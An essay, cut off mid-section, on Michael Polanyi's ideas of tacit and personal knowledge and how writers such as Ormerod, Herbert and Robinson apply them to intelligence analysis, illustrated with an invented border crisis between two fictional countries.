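# Polanyi's Tacit and Personal Knowledge in Intelligence Analysis

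## What do intelligence analysts have to judge, and what makes it complex?

Intelligence analysts turn collected information, some of it secret, into judgements that a government can act on. Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a chemist who became a philosopher, argued that all knowing relies on things the knower cannot fully state, and that anyone who claims to know something makes a personal commitment. Recently a few writers on intelligence, especially Owen Ormerod, have used his ideas to explain how analysts reach conclusions from incomplete and contradictory reports that may come from an enemy who wants to mislead them. Whether his ideas help depends on what the analysts' job involves.

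In *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Fingar (2011) described the American intelligence system, which he had helped to reorganise and which then employed roughly 100,000 people, about a fifth of them analysts. Some analysts interpret photographs or intercepted signals, while others specialise in foreign weapons, economies or politics. In his account, they all evaluate, combine and interpret information to warn officials of dangers, reduce their uncertainty and help them notice opportunities.

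### From reports to an assessment

In an invented case, two countries called Norland and Estmark share a border and have a long-running dispute. In early October, three Norland brigades move into a training area thirty kilometres from the border. Norland holds an exercise there every autumn and has announced this one, though it starts two weeks earlier than usual. Satellite photographs show tents, tanks, fuel trucks and, on the eighth day, a field hospital. Estmark's listening posts pick up a radio message that mentions the 20th but not what will happen then. An informant who drives for a Norland colonel reports that the army has cancelled officers' leave. Estmark's defence minister must decide by Friday whether to call up reserves, which would be expensive and might alarm Norland. An analyst in Estmark's intelligence service has to advise the minister whether Norland is preparing an attack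 or holding an exercise.

Analysts receive raw material, which the philosopher Miller (2022), in *National security intelligence activity*, distinguishes from the finished product that follows evaluation. In that evaluation, analysts judge how likely each item is to be true, how much it would matter if it were, and how reliable the source is. The photographs are excellent evidence that a hospital stands in a field, but poor evidence of its purpose. The driver is well placed to hear about leave, but not to know the reason for it.

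The analyst then has to fit the items together. Miller also uses troop movements as an example. Soldiers moving inside their own country may or may not threaten a neighbour, depending on the country's past behaviour, the force's size and readiness for battle, and its distance from the border. The analyst interprets each item through what Miller calls a "prior framework of understanding". Here, that framework is years of watching Norland's autumn exercises and knowing what the army usually brings.

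When information is missing, the analyst asks the collectors for it, for example whether the next satellite pass could cover the ammunition depots or whether the colonel's family has left the garrison town. Fingar says that guiding collectors has become harder because there is far more information to search and less time to search it. The analyst also has to find out what the minister already believes and which options are being considered. Fingar recalls that once American officials had decided to work with Beijing to stop Chinese missile sales to the Middle East, they wanted help with how to do it and had little use for further reports confirming past sales. The assessment may be a page long and due in hours. It gives a main judgement and the grounds for it, and a good one also describes the amount and kind of evidence.

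### Missing facts and unmade decisions

Some of what the analyst lacks is ordinary fact. Somebody in Norland knows whether the tanks carry live ammunition, and a sharper photograph or a better-placed informant could settle it. Whether Norland will attack is a different sort of question, because its president may not have decided, in which case there is no decision for a source to reveal. She may be waiting to see whether Estmark offers concessions or its minister calls up the reserves.

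Margolis (2020), in *Back to the Future*, classifies analytic work by a related contrast between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of something one could in principle know. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variability in the thing itself, and learning more about the present does not remove it. Crossing the two gives four domains, and a single event can fall into any of them, depending on what the client asks. Each domain can be illustrated with a question about the border.

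| Question | Gap in knowledge | Natural variability | Margolis's domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which brigades have arrived? | Small | Low | Defined |
| What orders do they hold today? | Large | Low | Complicated |
| How would Norland respond to a call-up of reserves? | Small | High | Complex |
| What will the military balance on this border be in ten years? | Large | High | Undefined |

Margolis gives a leader's decision calculus as an example of something "inherently unknowable". This seems to conflate two situations. If the president signed an attack order last week and locked it in a safe, her intention is a fact, however well hidden, and the analyst's uncertainty is epistemic. If she has not yet decided, no informant can report her choice. The analyst often cannot tell which situation applies, because the same troop deployments, fuel supplies and silence are consistent with both. Anwar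 Sadat kept his intentions to himself while preparing Egypt's 1973 war against Israel, and a decision known to only one person leaves little evidence.

An unmade decision also differs from chance events, such as heavy rain that delays an advance by turning the roads to mud, or a nervous sentry starting a fight that neither government wanted. Analysts can use weather records to estimate how often such rain falls, but they have no comparable record of how this president acts under this pressure, and her choice depends partly on what Estmark does next. An estimate of, say, a 30 per cent chance of attack may therefore combine ignorance of the orders, a decision not yet made and the possibility of accidents. The minister has good reason to ask how much each contributes, because waiting for more photographs helps only with the ignorance of the orders.

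Vukutu's *The epistemology of intelligence* makes the more radical claim that there is no fact of the matter about intentions. People misread their own, and market researchers learn little by asking shoppers whether they will buy a product that is not yet on sale. Analysts would do better to ask whether an actor has a strong tendency to behave in a certain way, and what would encourage or block it. The general claim is too strong, since a signed order is as much a fact as a tank. But the advice is good for the undecided president, because it directs attention to the conditions that affect her choice, some of which Estmark can change.

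Norland knows about the satellites. For Miller, the first feature of intelligence work is its adversarial setting, in which each side guards its own secrets, hunts for the other's and spreads falsehoods. The president may have massed the brigades so that Estmark would photograph them, as a bluff to extract concessions. Missing evidence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, imagines analysts who suspect a country of secret nuclear tests but find no radiation. There may have been no test, or the country may have hidden it well. Likewise, if nobody has seen ammunition trucks near the border, the analyst has to ask how likely it is that someone would have seen them if they were there.

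An enemy can also take control of a source. Vukutu recounts that during the Vietnam War the United States landed scores of teams of spies and saboteurs in North Vietnam. The North Vietnamese captured every team, executed some and forced others to work for them. The Americans could infer that their agents were under enemy control only because some slipped secret duress codes into their messages. If Norland's security police have caught the driver, his report about cancelled leave is evidence of what Norland wants Estmark to think.

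### Epistemic complexity

Matthew Herbert called this problem "epistemic complexity" in a 2006 article, "The Intelligence Analyst as Epistemologist". (Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of what justifies belief.) According to Robinson's summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Intelligence Analysis*, Herbert thinks the purpose of analysis is to manage this complexity wisely. The analyst has to establish what somebody knows, thinks and does not know, working from varied and often conflicting information, and then explain the situation to the people who must act. The analyst's subject therefore includes the brigades, what everyone does and does not know about them, and the grounds on which each person holds a view.

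On this account, a good border assessment records what each person knows or believes and why, as well as what nobody knows. The photo interpreter knows that a hospital has gone up because she can see it. The driver believes that the army has cancelled leave because a clerk told him, but he is guessing at the reason. The brigade commanders may honestly think they are on exercise, because their president has told them nothing else, so an intercepted conversation between two of them could be sincere and still prove little. The minister thinks Norland is bluffing because it bluffed three years ago. Nobody in Estmark knows what the 20th refers to. Admitting this takes some humility, and Mohr (2017), himself an analyst, doubts in *A Call for More Humility in Intelligence Analysis* that most of his colleagues regard humility as central to their work.

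A minister who reads only "Norland is probably preparing to attack" cannot tell which part of the judgement rests on a photograph and which on a clerk's gossip. This kind of complexity is also different from volume. Fifty more pictures of tents would give the analyst more material but make the judgement hardly any harder. It becomes much harder when a second informant confirms the cancelled leave but turns out to have heard about it from the driver, because what looked like two independent reports is then only one.

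According to the Vukutu post, Herbert relies on the standard philosophical definition of knowledge: a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she has a justification for believing it. The blogger objects that this gets the order wrong, because the analyst is still trying to find out what is true. But the objection confuses what knowledge is with how to check for it. Miller keeps the same definition and addresses the difficulty by separating knowledge from certainty. Intelligence officers could be mistaken about nearly everything they believe, so their confidence should match the strength of the evidence, and often it does not. Estmark's analyst cannot check her belief against the truth before Friday, but she can set out her grounds for it, which is a large part of what Herbert wants from her.

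The blogger also makes a stronger complaint, that Herbert writes as if agencies gathered knowledge in isolation, when each side's beliefs about the other's beliefs have consequences. If Norland's president concludes that Estmark expects an attack, she may call it off or bring it forward. This looks like a reason to add entries to the ledger for what Norland thinks Estmark thinks, and Herbert's description of the job leaves room for them. The blogger then suggests that whether to believe something may itself become a strategic decision, which is harder to accept. An agency can choose what to let an enemy think it believes. But if its officers choose their own beliefs the same way, they have no knowledge to pass on, as Miller argues of those who stop aiming at the truth.

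"Epistemic complexity" is Herbert's phrase, not Polanyi's, and later writers brought Polanyi into the discussion of intelligence. Robinson, for example, discusses both men in a single argument. Herbert describes what an analyst has to sort out, whereas Polanyi was trying to explain how anyone comes to see a pattern in many particulars.

In a second article, "The Motley of Intelligence Analysis" (2013), Herbert argued against the search for one professional model. In Robinson's summary, a good analyst can be a journalist, an actuary or a broker of expertise, as the situation requires. During the border crisis, one person might be all three in a day. She might report which units moved overnight, estimate how often build-ups of this size have ended in war, and find an army surgeon who can tell her whether that hospital is bigger than an exercise needs. Margolis's classification leads him to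 a similar view. He holds that an overnight update and a long-range projection demand such different skills that no single picture of successful analysis covers both.

Others want more uniformity. Marrin, in *Intelligence Analysis*, would turn the craft into a formal profession with standard practices across agencies, arguing that nothing at present ensures the reliability of an individual analyst's work. Herbert's point about roles does not resolve that worry, because the minister still needs some reason to trust the analyst. But the variety of roles does suggest that the checks will have to differ, since testing a news report is different from testing a set of odds.

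### The scientific ideal

Writers who draw on Polanyi are arguing with an older hope that intelligence analysis could be scientific. Its best-known exponent is Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who joined American intelligence shortly before Pearl Harbor. His 1949 book, *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*, opens with a chapter called "Intelligence is Knowledge". According to Robinson, Kent and the other founders were confident that analysts who gathered and evaluated enough data, guided by the scientific method, could come close to what Kent called the "probable objective situation" in other countries. They believed that these analysts, being neutral and independent, could then tell policymakers things the policymakers did not want to hear.

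Robinson calls this outlook positivism, the view that sound analysis comes from observable facts and neutral method, with nothing added by the analyst. The label does not fit Kent exactly. Robinson himself says Kent saw scientific research as a way to approach the truth, if not to reach it, and Miller credits Kent with separating knowledge of present conditions from predictions.

Agencies later brought the same hope to routine work through structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and less biased. In one, the analyst lists and questions the assumptions behind a judgement. In another, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, she scores every piece of evidence against every rival explanation. Much of the rationale came from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who drew on psychologists' research into how people handle incomplete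 and ambiguous information. American agencies had used some of these procedures on specialised subjects for decades. They extended them to mainstream work after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the official inquiry faulted analysts for not testing their assumptions or considering alternatives.

Under such a procedure, the analyst in the border case would write "attack" and "exercise" side by side and work through the hospital, the cancelled leave and the 20th. Robinson does not object to doing that eventually, but he is concerned with an earlier stage, when somebody has to decide what the minister's question really means and which of several hundred photographed objects are worth listing. He holds that this decision draws on an understanding the analyst cannot fully put into words.

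## What did Polanyi mean by tacit knowing and personal knowledge?

Robinson's claim draws on Polanyi's idea of tacit knowing, in which a person grasps or does something by relying on clues or skills they cannot fully state. Polanyi developed the idea to explain how scientists make discoveries.

Polanyi was born in Budapest. He qualified as a doctor, served as a medical officer in the First World War and wrote a doctoral thesis in chemistry while on sick leave. He did research in Germany until the Nazis came to power in 1933, then took a chair of physical chemistry at Manchester. Politics led him towards philosophy. In 1936 the Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told him that under socialism all research would serve the current Five Year Plan, and some British scientists wanted central planning too. Polanyi thought central planning would ruin science. He looked for a theory of science that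 explained why, but found that the usual positivist one did not match what scientists did. In 1948 he exchanged his chair for one in social science.

In *Science, Faith and Society* (1946), Polanyi described discovery as a personal art that written rules do little to help. *Personal Knowledge* (1958), his main work, grew out of lectures at Aberdeen and extends the argument to all knowing. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), a short book based on lectures at Yale, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Knowing and Being* (1969) collects essays in which he worked out the details. His vocabulary changes somewhat from book to book. As Gulick notes in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, Polanyi seldom defined his terms and expected readers to pick up their meaning from his usage.

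### Attending from one thing to another

In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) describes how people learn to find their way with a stick, as a blind man does. A beginner feels the stick jerk against his hand. With practice he stops noticing the jerks and feels the tip knock against a kerb a metre away. His hand still receives the same pressures, and he relies on them, but his attention is now on the kerb.

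Polanyi says that the blind man has subsidiary awareness of the pressures and focal awareness of the kerb. He also calls the pressures the proximal, or near, term and the kerb the distal, or far, term. A person attends *from* the near term *to* the far one, which gives the from-to structure its name. Tacit integration, the act that joins the two terms, differs from working out a conclusion because the blind man feels the kerb without having a list of pressures to reason from.

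Recognising a face has the same structure. People can pick out a face they know among a million others but usually cannot say how. They attend from the eyes, chin and hairline to the face. Polanyi mentions that the British police used a file of 550 facial features, from which a witness chose the nearest matches to build up a likeness, but that the result was only one clue among others. Photographs can fail too. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, a man called Gold, and recognised him only when he saw a film of him walking about.

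Medical students learning to read chest X-rays show how people acquire this ability. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, remarks that they struggle for weeks to make out true shapes in a picture of a lung. In the longer account in *Personal Knowledge*, a student watches a screen in a darkened room while a radiologist comments on a patient's chest. The student sees the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and suspects that the experts are imagining the rest. After some weeks of looking and listening, he begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs, and eventually he notices scars and signs of disease. He has to learn the language and the pictures together, since the comments mean little until he can see what they refer to, and he needs the comments to see it.

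A person has subsidiary awareness of a clue when he relies on it while attending to something else, whether or not he is conscious of it. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling his body, though he could not state the principles by which he keeps his balance. Other clues cannot be noticed at all, such as the contractions of the eye muscles that help a person judge distance.

### Four aspects of the structure

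In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University, Polanyi (1964) separates four aspects of tacit knowing, as he does in *The Tacit Dimension*. The functional aspect is the from-to relation, in which a person knows the near term by relying on it to attend to the far one.

The phenomenal aspect is how things look or feel after the integration. If someone moves a finger towards her eye, the finger seems to stay the same size. If she watches it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it approaches, because the paper blocks the view at the edges and from the other eye. Without the paper, she doesn't look at those surroundings, but they help make the finger look like a solid thing of constant size.

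The semantic aspect concerns meaning. For Polanyi, the stick's knock against the kerb is the meaning of the jerks in the hand, and a person's mood can be the meaning of her facial features. With the stick, the meaning appears some distance from the sensations that carry it. He thought meaning generally tends to move away from the knower like this, which is why he chose the words "proximal" and "distal".

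The ontological aspect concerns what tacit knowing is knowledge of, which Polanyi calls a "comprehensive entity". This is a whole, such as a person, a disease or a machine, that the particulars together form. Turkis (2025) takes this to be a claim about the structure of the world as well as the mind, and quotes *Personal Knowledge*: "every comprehension of a whole acknowledges the reality of it".

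But people can acknowledge the reality of something that is not there. Polanyi discusses a room built by the psychologist Adelbert Ames with skewed walls and ceiling, in which a small boy in one corner looks taller than a grown man in the other. Viewers see the room as rectangular because they rely on all the normal rooms they have seen. The integration is as smooth and convincing as a correct one, and knowing about the trick does not usually dispel the illusion. If viewers can tap the walls with a stick, they gather more clues and eventually see the room as it is. Polanyi accepts that this is a case of mistaken tacit knowing. So the ontological aspect can only be a claim to have found something real, and that claim may turn out to be false.

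Polanyi used the term "indwelling" for relying on something so fully that one attends through it. His model was the body, which people know almost entirely by using it to deal with other things. A practised user comes to rely on a stick as he relies on his hand, and Polanyi thought people dwell in languages and in their cultural heritage in much the same way. They can also dwell in another person's actions, as when chess players enter into a master's thinking by replaying the master's games. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey had argued that indwelling distinguishes the study of human beings from natural science. Polanyi thought the two differ only in degree, because an astronomer also dwells in the clues she relies on, though less deeply than a biographer does.

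### What the electric-shock experiments support

In *The Tacit Dimension* Polanyi cites two psychology experiments. In 1949 Lazarus and McCleary showed people a large number of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when questioned. In 1956 Eriksen and Kuethe gave people a shock whenever they said an association to certain "shock words". The subjects learned to avoid these associations, but when questioned did not seem to know they were doing so.

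Polanyi fitted both results into the from-to structure. The subjects attended to the shock and relied on the syllables or associations only as signs of it. He also thought the experiments removed an apparent contradiction. If a man says he knows something he cannot tell, we can fairly ask how he knows that he knows it. In the laboratory, an observer who has the list of shock syllables can see that a subject has learned which syllables bring a shock but cannot report them.

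These results only weakly support a general theory of knowledge, and Polanyi was fairly candid about this. He wrote in 1962 that such studies had covered only a narrow part of the subject and had "thrown no light on its structure", though they might convince sceptics that unspecifiable knowledge exists. Four years later he added that he relied on them so much only because he had already established the structure from better-documented evidence. That evidence came mainly from Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive wholes rather than separate parts.

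There is also some doubt about what the syllable experiment found. In 1962 Polanyi said that the subjects identified the shock syllables wrongly, but in the 1964 lecture he said that they could not identify them. A subject who answers wrongly may still have seen part of the syllable. Her body could react to that part while she has to name a single syllable. She would then have poor information that she reports badly, which is less remarkable than knowledge she cannot report at all. Eriksen challenged the findings in 1956 but, by Polanyi's account, accepted them in 1960.

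Some of Eriksen and Kuethe's subjects realised what was happening and deliberately avoided the shocks, and they behaved differently from those who learned without noticing. So one person could state what another knew only tacitly. A later experiment by Hefferline and colleagues comes closer to what Polanyi needed. Its subjects learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel, which the experimenters could detect only by amplifying its electrical signal a million times. Even careful questioning would not have led the subjects to describe the twitch.

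At most, the shock experiments show that people can learn a simple connection without being able to report it. To extend this finding to a radiologist's diagnosis, Polanyi has to argue that the two have the same structure, which the experiments do not test. The experimenters also made learning easy by fixing a rule and delivering the shock promptly whenever it applied. People who learn in less orderly conditions might pick up connections that do not exist.

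### Taking the whole apart and putting it back together

If a person repeats the word "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of her lips, the word's meaning fades. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse his movements. In Polanyi's terms, the sound and the finger movements have meaning through what they contribute to the sentence or the music. Someone who looks *at* them stops attending *from* them, and the meaning is lost. Polanyi admits that this loss is hardly ever complete, because an established meaning is tenacious.

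Nor can people always replace the integration by following an explicit rule. Polanyi offers one for riding a bicycle. If the rider starts to tip over at an angle α while travelling at speed *v*, he should steer into a curve on that side with a radius *r* proportional to the square of his speed divided by the angle:

*r* ∝ *v*²/α

At twice the speed, a cyclist tilting at the same angle needs to steer a curve with four times the radius. This rule is true, but most people who can ride a bicycle have never heard of it, and it is useless to a beginner who is about to fall off.

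Spectacles that swap left and right give another example. The wearer needs only one rule, that whatever appears on the right is really on the left, but applying it takes too long, and he blunders about for days. If he keeps trying, he learns to find his way without consulting the rule. The psychologist George Stratton, who first reported the effect in 1896, could get about after eight days in inverting spectacles. In a 1952 study by Snyder and Pronko, a man wearing lenses that turned everything upside down was admiring the view from a tall building when someone asked him whether it looked upside down. He said he wished they had not asked. He had not thought about it until then, but when he compared the view with how things used to look, he had to say that it did.

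Polanyi thinks experts can benefit from examining their intuitions. He says that analysing a characteristic appearance, such as that of a face or a disease, tends to make us lose sight of the whole, but deepens our understanding if we then put the elements back together. He says the same of motion studies, which break a skill into its component movements and can help in training if the learner then combines them. In the 1966 essay he calls the two activities interiorisation, which gives things meaning, and alienation, which strips it away, and says that people can develop meaning further by alternating them.

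A radiologist might look at a film, form an impression that something is wrong, and then check the heart, the lungs and the ribs one at a time. She notices a faint line near the edge of one lung, and when she looks at the whole film again, she sees it differently. The list of features has informed her perception without replacing it. In Polanyi's own example, a learner memorises the text of a driving manual, matches the illustrations to the pedals and levers, and practises until the instructions have sunk to the back of her mind and become part of her skill.

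Writers who apply Polanyi often repeat his warning that focusing on details can destroy our grasp of the whole, but omit his recommendation to alternate between the two. The warning is mainly about trying to do both at the same moment. A pianist gets into trouble if he watches his fingers during a concert, but that doesn't mean practising the left hand alone the day before harmed him. A person with an hour to study a photograph can move between the details and the whole as often as she likes. Polanyi's argument gives her no reason to avoid taking the whole apart, only a reason to return to it afterwards.

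Polanyi does think there is a limit to how far analysis can go. Criticism can reveal a great deal about a painting, but he thinks it yields maxims, and applying a maxim well is itself a skill. In his view, a complete set of rules for producing art would turn it into a mathematical operation and so destroy it as art. He is stating his position here more than arguing for it, since someone who believed complete rules were possible would not be troubled by that description.

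### The personal coefficient

Polanyi holds that every factual claim contains a contribution from the person who makes it, because integration is something a person does and can do badly. In *Personal Knowledge* he calls this contribution the personal coefficient and insists that it is a necessary part of knowledge rather than a defect to remove.

One part of it is appraisal. Suppose a chemist gets a result that contradicts a well-established theory. The result may refute the theory, or the flask may have been contaminated. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would prove it false. Polanyi replied, in a passage Gulick quotes, that experience presents only apparent contradictions, and that there is no strict rule for telling which are real. The chemist can repeat the experiment and clean the glassware, but eventually she has to judge whether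 she has checked enough. She also has to judge beforehand whether the problem is worth years of work.

Another part is what he calls intellectual passion, the desire to make sense of things and the satisfaction of doing so. He contrasts it with appetite, because eating a loaf leaves none for anyone else, while an elegant proof can give others the same pleasure it gave the mathematician who found it. In science, this passion leads researchers to select some facts as interesting and keeps them looking for a solution they cannot yet describe. But a scientist who longs for a pattern may see one that is not there. Polanyi was aware of this danger and wrote that a scientist must strive against self-deception.

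Polanyi relies on commitment to distinguish the personal from the subjective. In his view, someone who makes a sincere claim accepts responsibility for its truth and submits to standards they did not invent for their own convenience. Tiredness and pain are subjective because a person simply undergoes them, whereas a doctor who concludes that a patient has pneumonia is doing something that can be done rightly or wrongly. In *The Tacit-Explicit Connection*, Jha quotes Polanyi's description of comprehension as "neither an arbitrary act, nor a passive experience, but a responsible act".

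The doctor also means that the patient has pneumonia no matter who is asking, so she would think a colleague who denied it was mistaken. Polanyi calls this universal intent, which means holding a belief as true for everyone, not merely as one's own opinion. He distinguished it from "established universality", because a scientist cannot know whether others will accept her claims. Universal intent describes how someone holds a belief and cannot show that the belief is true, since a sincere crank has it too. Polanyi relied on a community of scientists to correct its members, and critics have asked whether that is enough to keep his theory from relativism.

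In Polanyi's view, the doctor and the scientist are answerable to a reality that exists independently of them. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) quotes a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* in which a discoverer has "a compelling sense of responsibility for the pursuit of a hidden truth". The discoverer is convinced that there is something to find, and uses personal judgement to relate the evidence to it.

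Polanyi defines the real as whatever may yet show itself in an unlimited range of unexpected ways. He therefore says that a mind is more real than its outward signs, because it is likely to show itself in more ways, some of them surprising. This is an odd use of "real", and "fertile" might be a better word. But in practice, the definition implies that a real pattern should turn up in evidence that the person who found it had not yet seen. If a doctor correctly diagnoses a disease from an X-ray, for example, the disease should eventually show in the patient's temperature or blood.

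A committed believer may not respond as she should when new evidence contradicts her belief. Polanyi concedes that explicit reasoning has an advantage here, because people can examine each premise and step, and new evidence can refute the conclusion. A tacit integration is much harder to retrace because the person may be unable to identify some of its clues, and the resulting interpretation may survive facts that conflict with it. Polanyi says that intuition, which he defines as reaching a conclusion without knowing the steps, is "certainly not infallible".

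### Three claims in one slogan

Polanyi's statement that "we can know more than we can tell" can mean that people leave some of their knowledge unstated, that some of it is impossible to state, or that all stated knowledge depends on unstated knowing. People often treat these claims as one, although each needs a different argument.

Everyday skills show that people leave some knowledge unstated. They ride bicycles and recognise friends without being able to explain how, and some subjects in the shock experiments were in a similar position. Hardly anyone would deny this, and someone could still write the knowledge down later, as motion studies partly do. Polanyi replies to people who cite motion studies against him that the cyclist knew how to ride before anyone carried out the study. This is true, but it supports only the claim that her knowledge was unstated at the time.

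The claim that some knowledge cannot be stated at all is much harder to establish. One argument is that a person cannot examine a clue in itself while relying on it. She therefore cannot describe it at that moment, but perhaps she could an hour later, or a colleague could do it for her. Gulick similarly distinguishes clues that people can sometimes identify afterwards from deeply embodied skills that they may never be able to specify. Another argument appeals to clues below the level of awareness, such as the twitches in Hefferline's experiment, which the experimenter can describe using an amplifier even though the subject cannot.

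*Personal Knowledge* makes a more ambitious argument from anatomy. Polanyi imagines that all human bodies are identical and that a student has memorised drawings of one cut into a thousand thin slices. The student would have data that fully determine how the organs are arranged, yet, Polanyi says, would not know the arrangement as a surgeon does. He calls the surgeon's knowledge ineffable. He is right that having the data is different from understanding them. But if the drawings and their order fix the position of every organ, they seem to make the arrangement explicit. No drawing or sentence could contain the student's grasp of it, because grasping is something the student has to do. Later writers have argued about which kinds of tacit knowledge people can put into words.

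Polanyi's best argument supports the claim that all stated knowledge rests on unstated knowing. A statement is useless to people who do not understand it or cannot tell what it applies to. Someone can write a further rule explaining how to apply it, but readers must understand and apply that rule too, and the same is true of any rule added after it. Eventually somebody has to recognise, without further instruction, what kind of thing the words refer to. A teacher may point to an example, but the pupil still has to work out which feature of it the teacher means. Polanyi concludes that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

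On this argument, people might still be able to put every piece of background understanding into words, one at a time, as long as they rely on some other piece while they do it. The argument also doesn't show how good anyone's judgement is. A clerk reading a thermometer and a doctor with a hunch about a rare disease both depend on tacit knowing, but that is no reason to trust the hunch as much as the temperature, or to prefer it to a written rule.

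It is also debatable whether all of this should count as knowledge. A reviewer of *The Tacit Dimension* in the *Review of Metaphysics* (1967) called that Polanyi's crucial, unjustified assumption, and asked why tacit "knowing" is not simply behaviour that follows a pattern. Polanyi had given a partial answer in 1962. He noted that perception can be mistaken but is quite likely to be true, and took this as a sign that it is a kind of inference, even though nobody spells out the steps. On this view, people can be right or wrong in what they tacitly know, but being right is not enough for knowledge, since a lucky guess can also be right. In the syllable experiment, the experimenters could tell that their subjects had learned something by comparing the subjects' reactions over many trials with the list, which someone who has only her own feeling of knowing cannot do.

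## How have Polanyi's ideas been applied to intelligence analysis?

Polanyi developed his theory by thinking about scientists and doctors. Owen Ormerod applied it to intelligence, first in *Advancing the Epistemology of Intelligence Analysis* (2018) and then in "Michael Polanyi and the Epistemology of Intelligence Analysis", an article in *Intelligence and National Security* (2021). Later writers mostly start from these two texts. Sfetcu, in *Polanyi's tacit knowledge applied in intelligence* (2019), summarised the first and quoted a long passage from it. Robinson, in an unfinished 2024 draft, relied on the second and added his own arguments.

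Few other works apply Polanyi's ideas to intelligence analysis. Niemoczynski (2025) reviewed work on knowledge and intelligence analysis and sorted it into two schools, one concerned with defining knowledge and the other with psychology, but did not mention Polanyi in either. The writers who do use Polanyi describe analysts' work in his terms but have not tested whether analysts who rely more on tacit knowledge are right more often. *Learning by doing* (Hoffman, 2024) comes closer to practice. It describes graduate students at Mercyhurst University who learn to run a project using publicly available information, but it examines how people acquire tacit knowledge, not how accurate it makes them.

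### Ormerod's argument

Put in steps, the argument that Sfetcu reports runs roughly as follows:

1. No single scientific method leads from observations to discoveries.
2. Scientists therefore have to draw on their personal knowledge.
3. Analysts solve problems in much the same way as scientists.
4. So an analyst's claim to know something is built from the bottom up, out of her own knowledge, and includes her personal coefficient (her own contribution of appraisal and commitment).

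According to Sfetcu, Ormerod keeps Polanyi's belief in an independent reality, so he does not mean that an assessment is true only for the person who wrote it.

The first step is right if it means that scientists have no *complete* method. As Polanyi argued, no rule determines when a chemist has checked a surprising result enough. But chemists have many partial methods, such as running a control sample or repeating a measurement on a different instrument. So the second step should be that scientists rely on personal knowledge for whatever their methods leave open. They may rely on it heavily when choosing a research problem and very little when weighing a powder.

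Ormerod also argues that analysts' work is too varied for "a single overarching 'top down' approach" to what counts as knowledge. Herbert and Margolis made similar points about roles and skills. But variety alone doesn't show that knowledge depends on the person who has it. A hospital laboratory runs hundreds of different tests and has a written procedure for each. Someone who wanted to keep the personal element out of intelligence could accept this variety and propose many kinds of method.

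In the passage, "bottom-up" also describes authority. Polanyi wrote that scientific opinion has an authority "established between scientists, not above them", because researchers in neighbouring fields judge one another's work and nobody is in charge of the whole. Ormerod takes this as a model for the authority of knowledge claims in general, but it describes most intelligence services poorly. In Estmark, a section chief edits the analyst's draft, and the service then issues it under its own name. The analyst contributes her personal knowledge from the bottom of the hierarchy, but her superiors decide what the service claims to know. Robinson admits that intelligence is probably more centrally ordered than science, but he thinks analysts keep some freedom. He suggests studying how they coordinate by adjusting to one another, as Polanyi said scientists do.

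Sfetcu's *Epistemology of Intelligence Agencies* (2019) includes the same summary of Ormerod, although the book as a whole calls for a more scientific approach to intelligence. Polanyi objected to the positivist picture of science, so someone can agree with him and still want analysts to work more like scientists.

### From a suspicious date to an assessment

In the account of discovery that Sfetcu takes from *Science, Faith and Society*, an inquiry begins when someone finds certain impressions unusual and suggestive. She then collects clues with a particular kind of solution in mind, and finally guesses at a specific solution. The easiest way to judge Ormerod's case for treating analysts like scientists is to follow the Estmark analyst through these stages.

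Norland's exercise starts two weeks early. A newcomer to the desk would see nothing unusual in the announced date, but the analyst has watched ten of these exercises and knows that the army normally waits until after the harvest, because so many of its reservists are farmers. She sees the date as a problem before anyone has asked her about it. Robinson's point about the early stage of an inquiry applies here, since even a specific task leaves her to judge what the question means. The minister wants to know whether Norland will attack, so the analyst has to decide whether a raid on one border post would count.

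The Estmark analyst also has to choose what to look at. According to Robinson, Ormerod says that analysts use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to direct their attention to suggestive features, and that they keep in mind similar problems whose solutions they know. She remembers Norland's bluff three years ago, so she looks for whatever was missing then, such as bridging equipment. If she had first thought of a war that began under cover of an exercise, she would be looking for signs of concealment. Polanyi held that observation already depends on a hypothesis. If so, her choice of precedent may settle much of her assessment before she has weighed any reports, which is a reason to ask a colleague which precedent he thought of.

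By the eighth day she is reading the reports together rather than one at a time. Ormerod uses Polanyi's term "indwelling" for the way analysts draw data and theories together to explain what a problem means. She interprets the driver's report using what she knows about garrison gossip, and the photographs using what she believes about how Norland's generals fight. Robinson repeats the warning against focusing too narrowly on the parts, but he also quotes Polanyi's advice to alternate between parts and whole, which is more useful to someone who must decide by Friday. The beliefs she uses to interpret the evidence are the ones she is least likely to question. If she is wrong about the generals, she will misread every new photograph in the same direction, much as people misjudge the height of the boy in Ames's skewed room.

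Together, the early start, the hospital and the cancelled leave then look to the analyst like signs of an army that expects casualties. Ormerod would call this tacit integration, and he writes that "tacit knowing is what makes perception possible". But an assessment is only partly like a perception. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi stretched the findings of Gestalt psychology too far when he took the relation between a figure and its background as the model for all knowing. A photo interpreter who recognises a field hospital is doing something very like Polanyi's medical student reading X-rays. But concluding that Norland's president is preparing a war takes days of reading, drafting and arguing with colleagues, and the analyst can write down many of the steps. The pieces may well seem to fit at some moment during those days, but that is one event among several, and she could reject the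 idea the next morning.

### Is analysis really synthesis?

Pili (2022), in *Deciphering intelligence analysis*, questions whether intelligence analysis is really analysis and concludes that its goal is synthesis. Analysing something means taking it apart, as a philosopher does when separating the concept of knowledge into belief, truth and justification. Intelligence analysts, he argues, spend much less time disentangling the components of an abstract problem than putting sensory data and other information into a structure.

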